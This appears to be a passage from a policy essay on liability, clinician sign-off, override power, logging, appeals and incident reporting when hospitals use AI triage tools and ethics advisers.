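The nurse is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the record. A court would generally ask what a reasonably careful nurse would have done with the same information. Having followed the computer's suggestion is not much of a defence, though a nurse who overrides a correct suggestion could also be at fault. The emergency doctor is unlikely to be sued because he or she never saw the patient or knew that she was waiting.

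In a declared crisis, responsibility would shift towards the triage team and whoever wrote the plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states protected hospitals and staff from lawsuits over ordinary negligence, though generally not over gross negligence. Such protection may be fair to people who have to choose between dying patients, but it leaves an injured patient's family with fewer ways to find out what happened.

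How the blame divides between the hospital and the developer depends on the risk the tool predicted for the woman, which the nurse may never have seen. If the tool put her risk at 7%, the old cutoff would have flagged her and the new one did not, so the hospital's change caused the miss. If it put her risk at 1%, neither cutoff would have flagged her, and the model itself was the main problem. Her family can find this out only if someone has kept the predicted risk, the cutoff and the software version. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, since patients in many places have two or three years to sue.

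### What a signature is worth

Hospitals and suppliers often respond to liability concerns by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the clinician has enough time to check the system's advice, enough information to judge it, and the power to refuse it.

Time is the simplest to measure. If a nurse sees 10 patients an hour, she has six minutes for each. If taking the history and vital signs takes five minutes, and properly checking the tool's suggestion takes three, she can check the suggestion for at most one patient in three, although she will sign for all 10. The FDA uses similar reasoning in its guidance, which treats urgency as a cause of automation bias.

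A nurse who has time still needs to know which information the tool used. If the screen shows only "level 4", she can't tell whether that included the jaw pain. Even a good explanation may not be enough, because it covers only the information the tool had.

Clinicians' power to override a program is the hardest part of oversight to judge from outside. The agreement at UMass Memorial gives nurses this power by protecting those who override KATE. A hospital that requires a written justification for each override, but none for each acceptance, takes power away without banning overrides. A junior doctor who disagrees with both the program and a consultant at night may also have less power to refuse than the policy gives them.

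Without these conditions, the signature mainly determines who is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Yang and Xu similarly argue that safe use can't rest on individual vigilance when staff are short of time. Before relying on sign-off, a hospital could include a few deliberately wrong suggestions in a training exercise and count how many of them the staff reject.

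### Safeguards in use and on paper

Naming a person responsible for each AI system is the easiest safeguard to set up. In England, NHS organisations that introduce health software have for years had to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who approves a written record of the software's hazards. The person responsible for a triage tool or AI ethics adviser should also have the authority to suspend it, because someone who can only write reports can't stop the use of a system they consider unsafe.

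Hospitals can record advice and overrides wherever the tool is part of the electronic health record. Yang and Xu propose this along with a route for escalating disputed outputs, but their article is conceptual and tests neither. For ethics advice, the record should include the question as the user typed it, because a doctor can get a different answer by leaving out the family's objection. Hospitals can't keep such a record when staff use private chatbot accounts, which is a good reason to provide approved accounts.

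The law already requires disclosure to patients in some cases. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Under the AI Act, people affected by an Annex III system will have a right to know about it and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation. It is less clear whether these rights will apply when the tool also counts as a medical device, as most triage tools probably will. Disclosure also has limited value in an emergency, because a patient with chest pain can't realistically object to the software. It matters more in an ethics dispute, where a patient's daughter could ask what information the program had about her mother and correct it.

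Some crisis plans allow appeals, but there is little evidence on how they work. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy lets patients or families appeal an initial decision only on the ground that the triage team miscalculated the score. Decisions to withdraw a ventilator can be appealed on wider grounds, to a committee independent of both the triage team and the treating doctors. The hospitals in the ventilator studies never had to ration, so those studies can't show whether a committee could decide quickly enough.

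Appeals also have a fairness problem. If a family wins a ventilator on appeal, another patient loses it, and that patient's family is probably not present. Articulate relatives will appeal more often than frightened ones, and a patient with no relatives may not appeal at all. An automatic check of every patient about to be refused would be fairer than waiting for appeals. Checking the arithmetic and looking for a disability that distorts the score might take only a few minutes.

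Crisis plans commonly include review by people outside the treating team, and the German law required it. Hospital ethics services could review disputed advice from software in the same way, but most are too small to do so quickly. Publishing the rules, as organ allocation bodies do, lets outsiders find faults that an internal committee misses.

Incident reporting is the best established of these safeguards, at least for devices. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, a US hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, though most incidents involving medical devices will still go through the existing device system.

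Someone has to recognise an incident before it can be reported. Staff may attribute the woman's cardiac arrest to a busy night and never check what the software suggested. A hospital could avoid this by automatically reviewing the tool's output whenever a patient rated level 4 or 5 dies or goes to intensive care within a day. Bad ethics advice is harder to detect, because the records of a patient who dies after staff withdraw treatment look the same whether the advice was good or bad. An ethics adviser that isn't a medical device also has no national reporting system of its own. Hospitals that try one could agree to report disputed cases, with patients' details removed, to a shared register that accepts reports from relatives and nurses as well as doctors.
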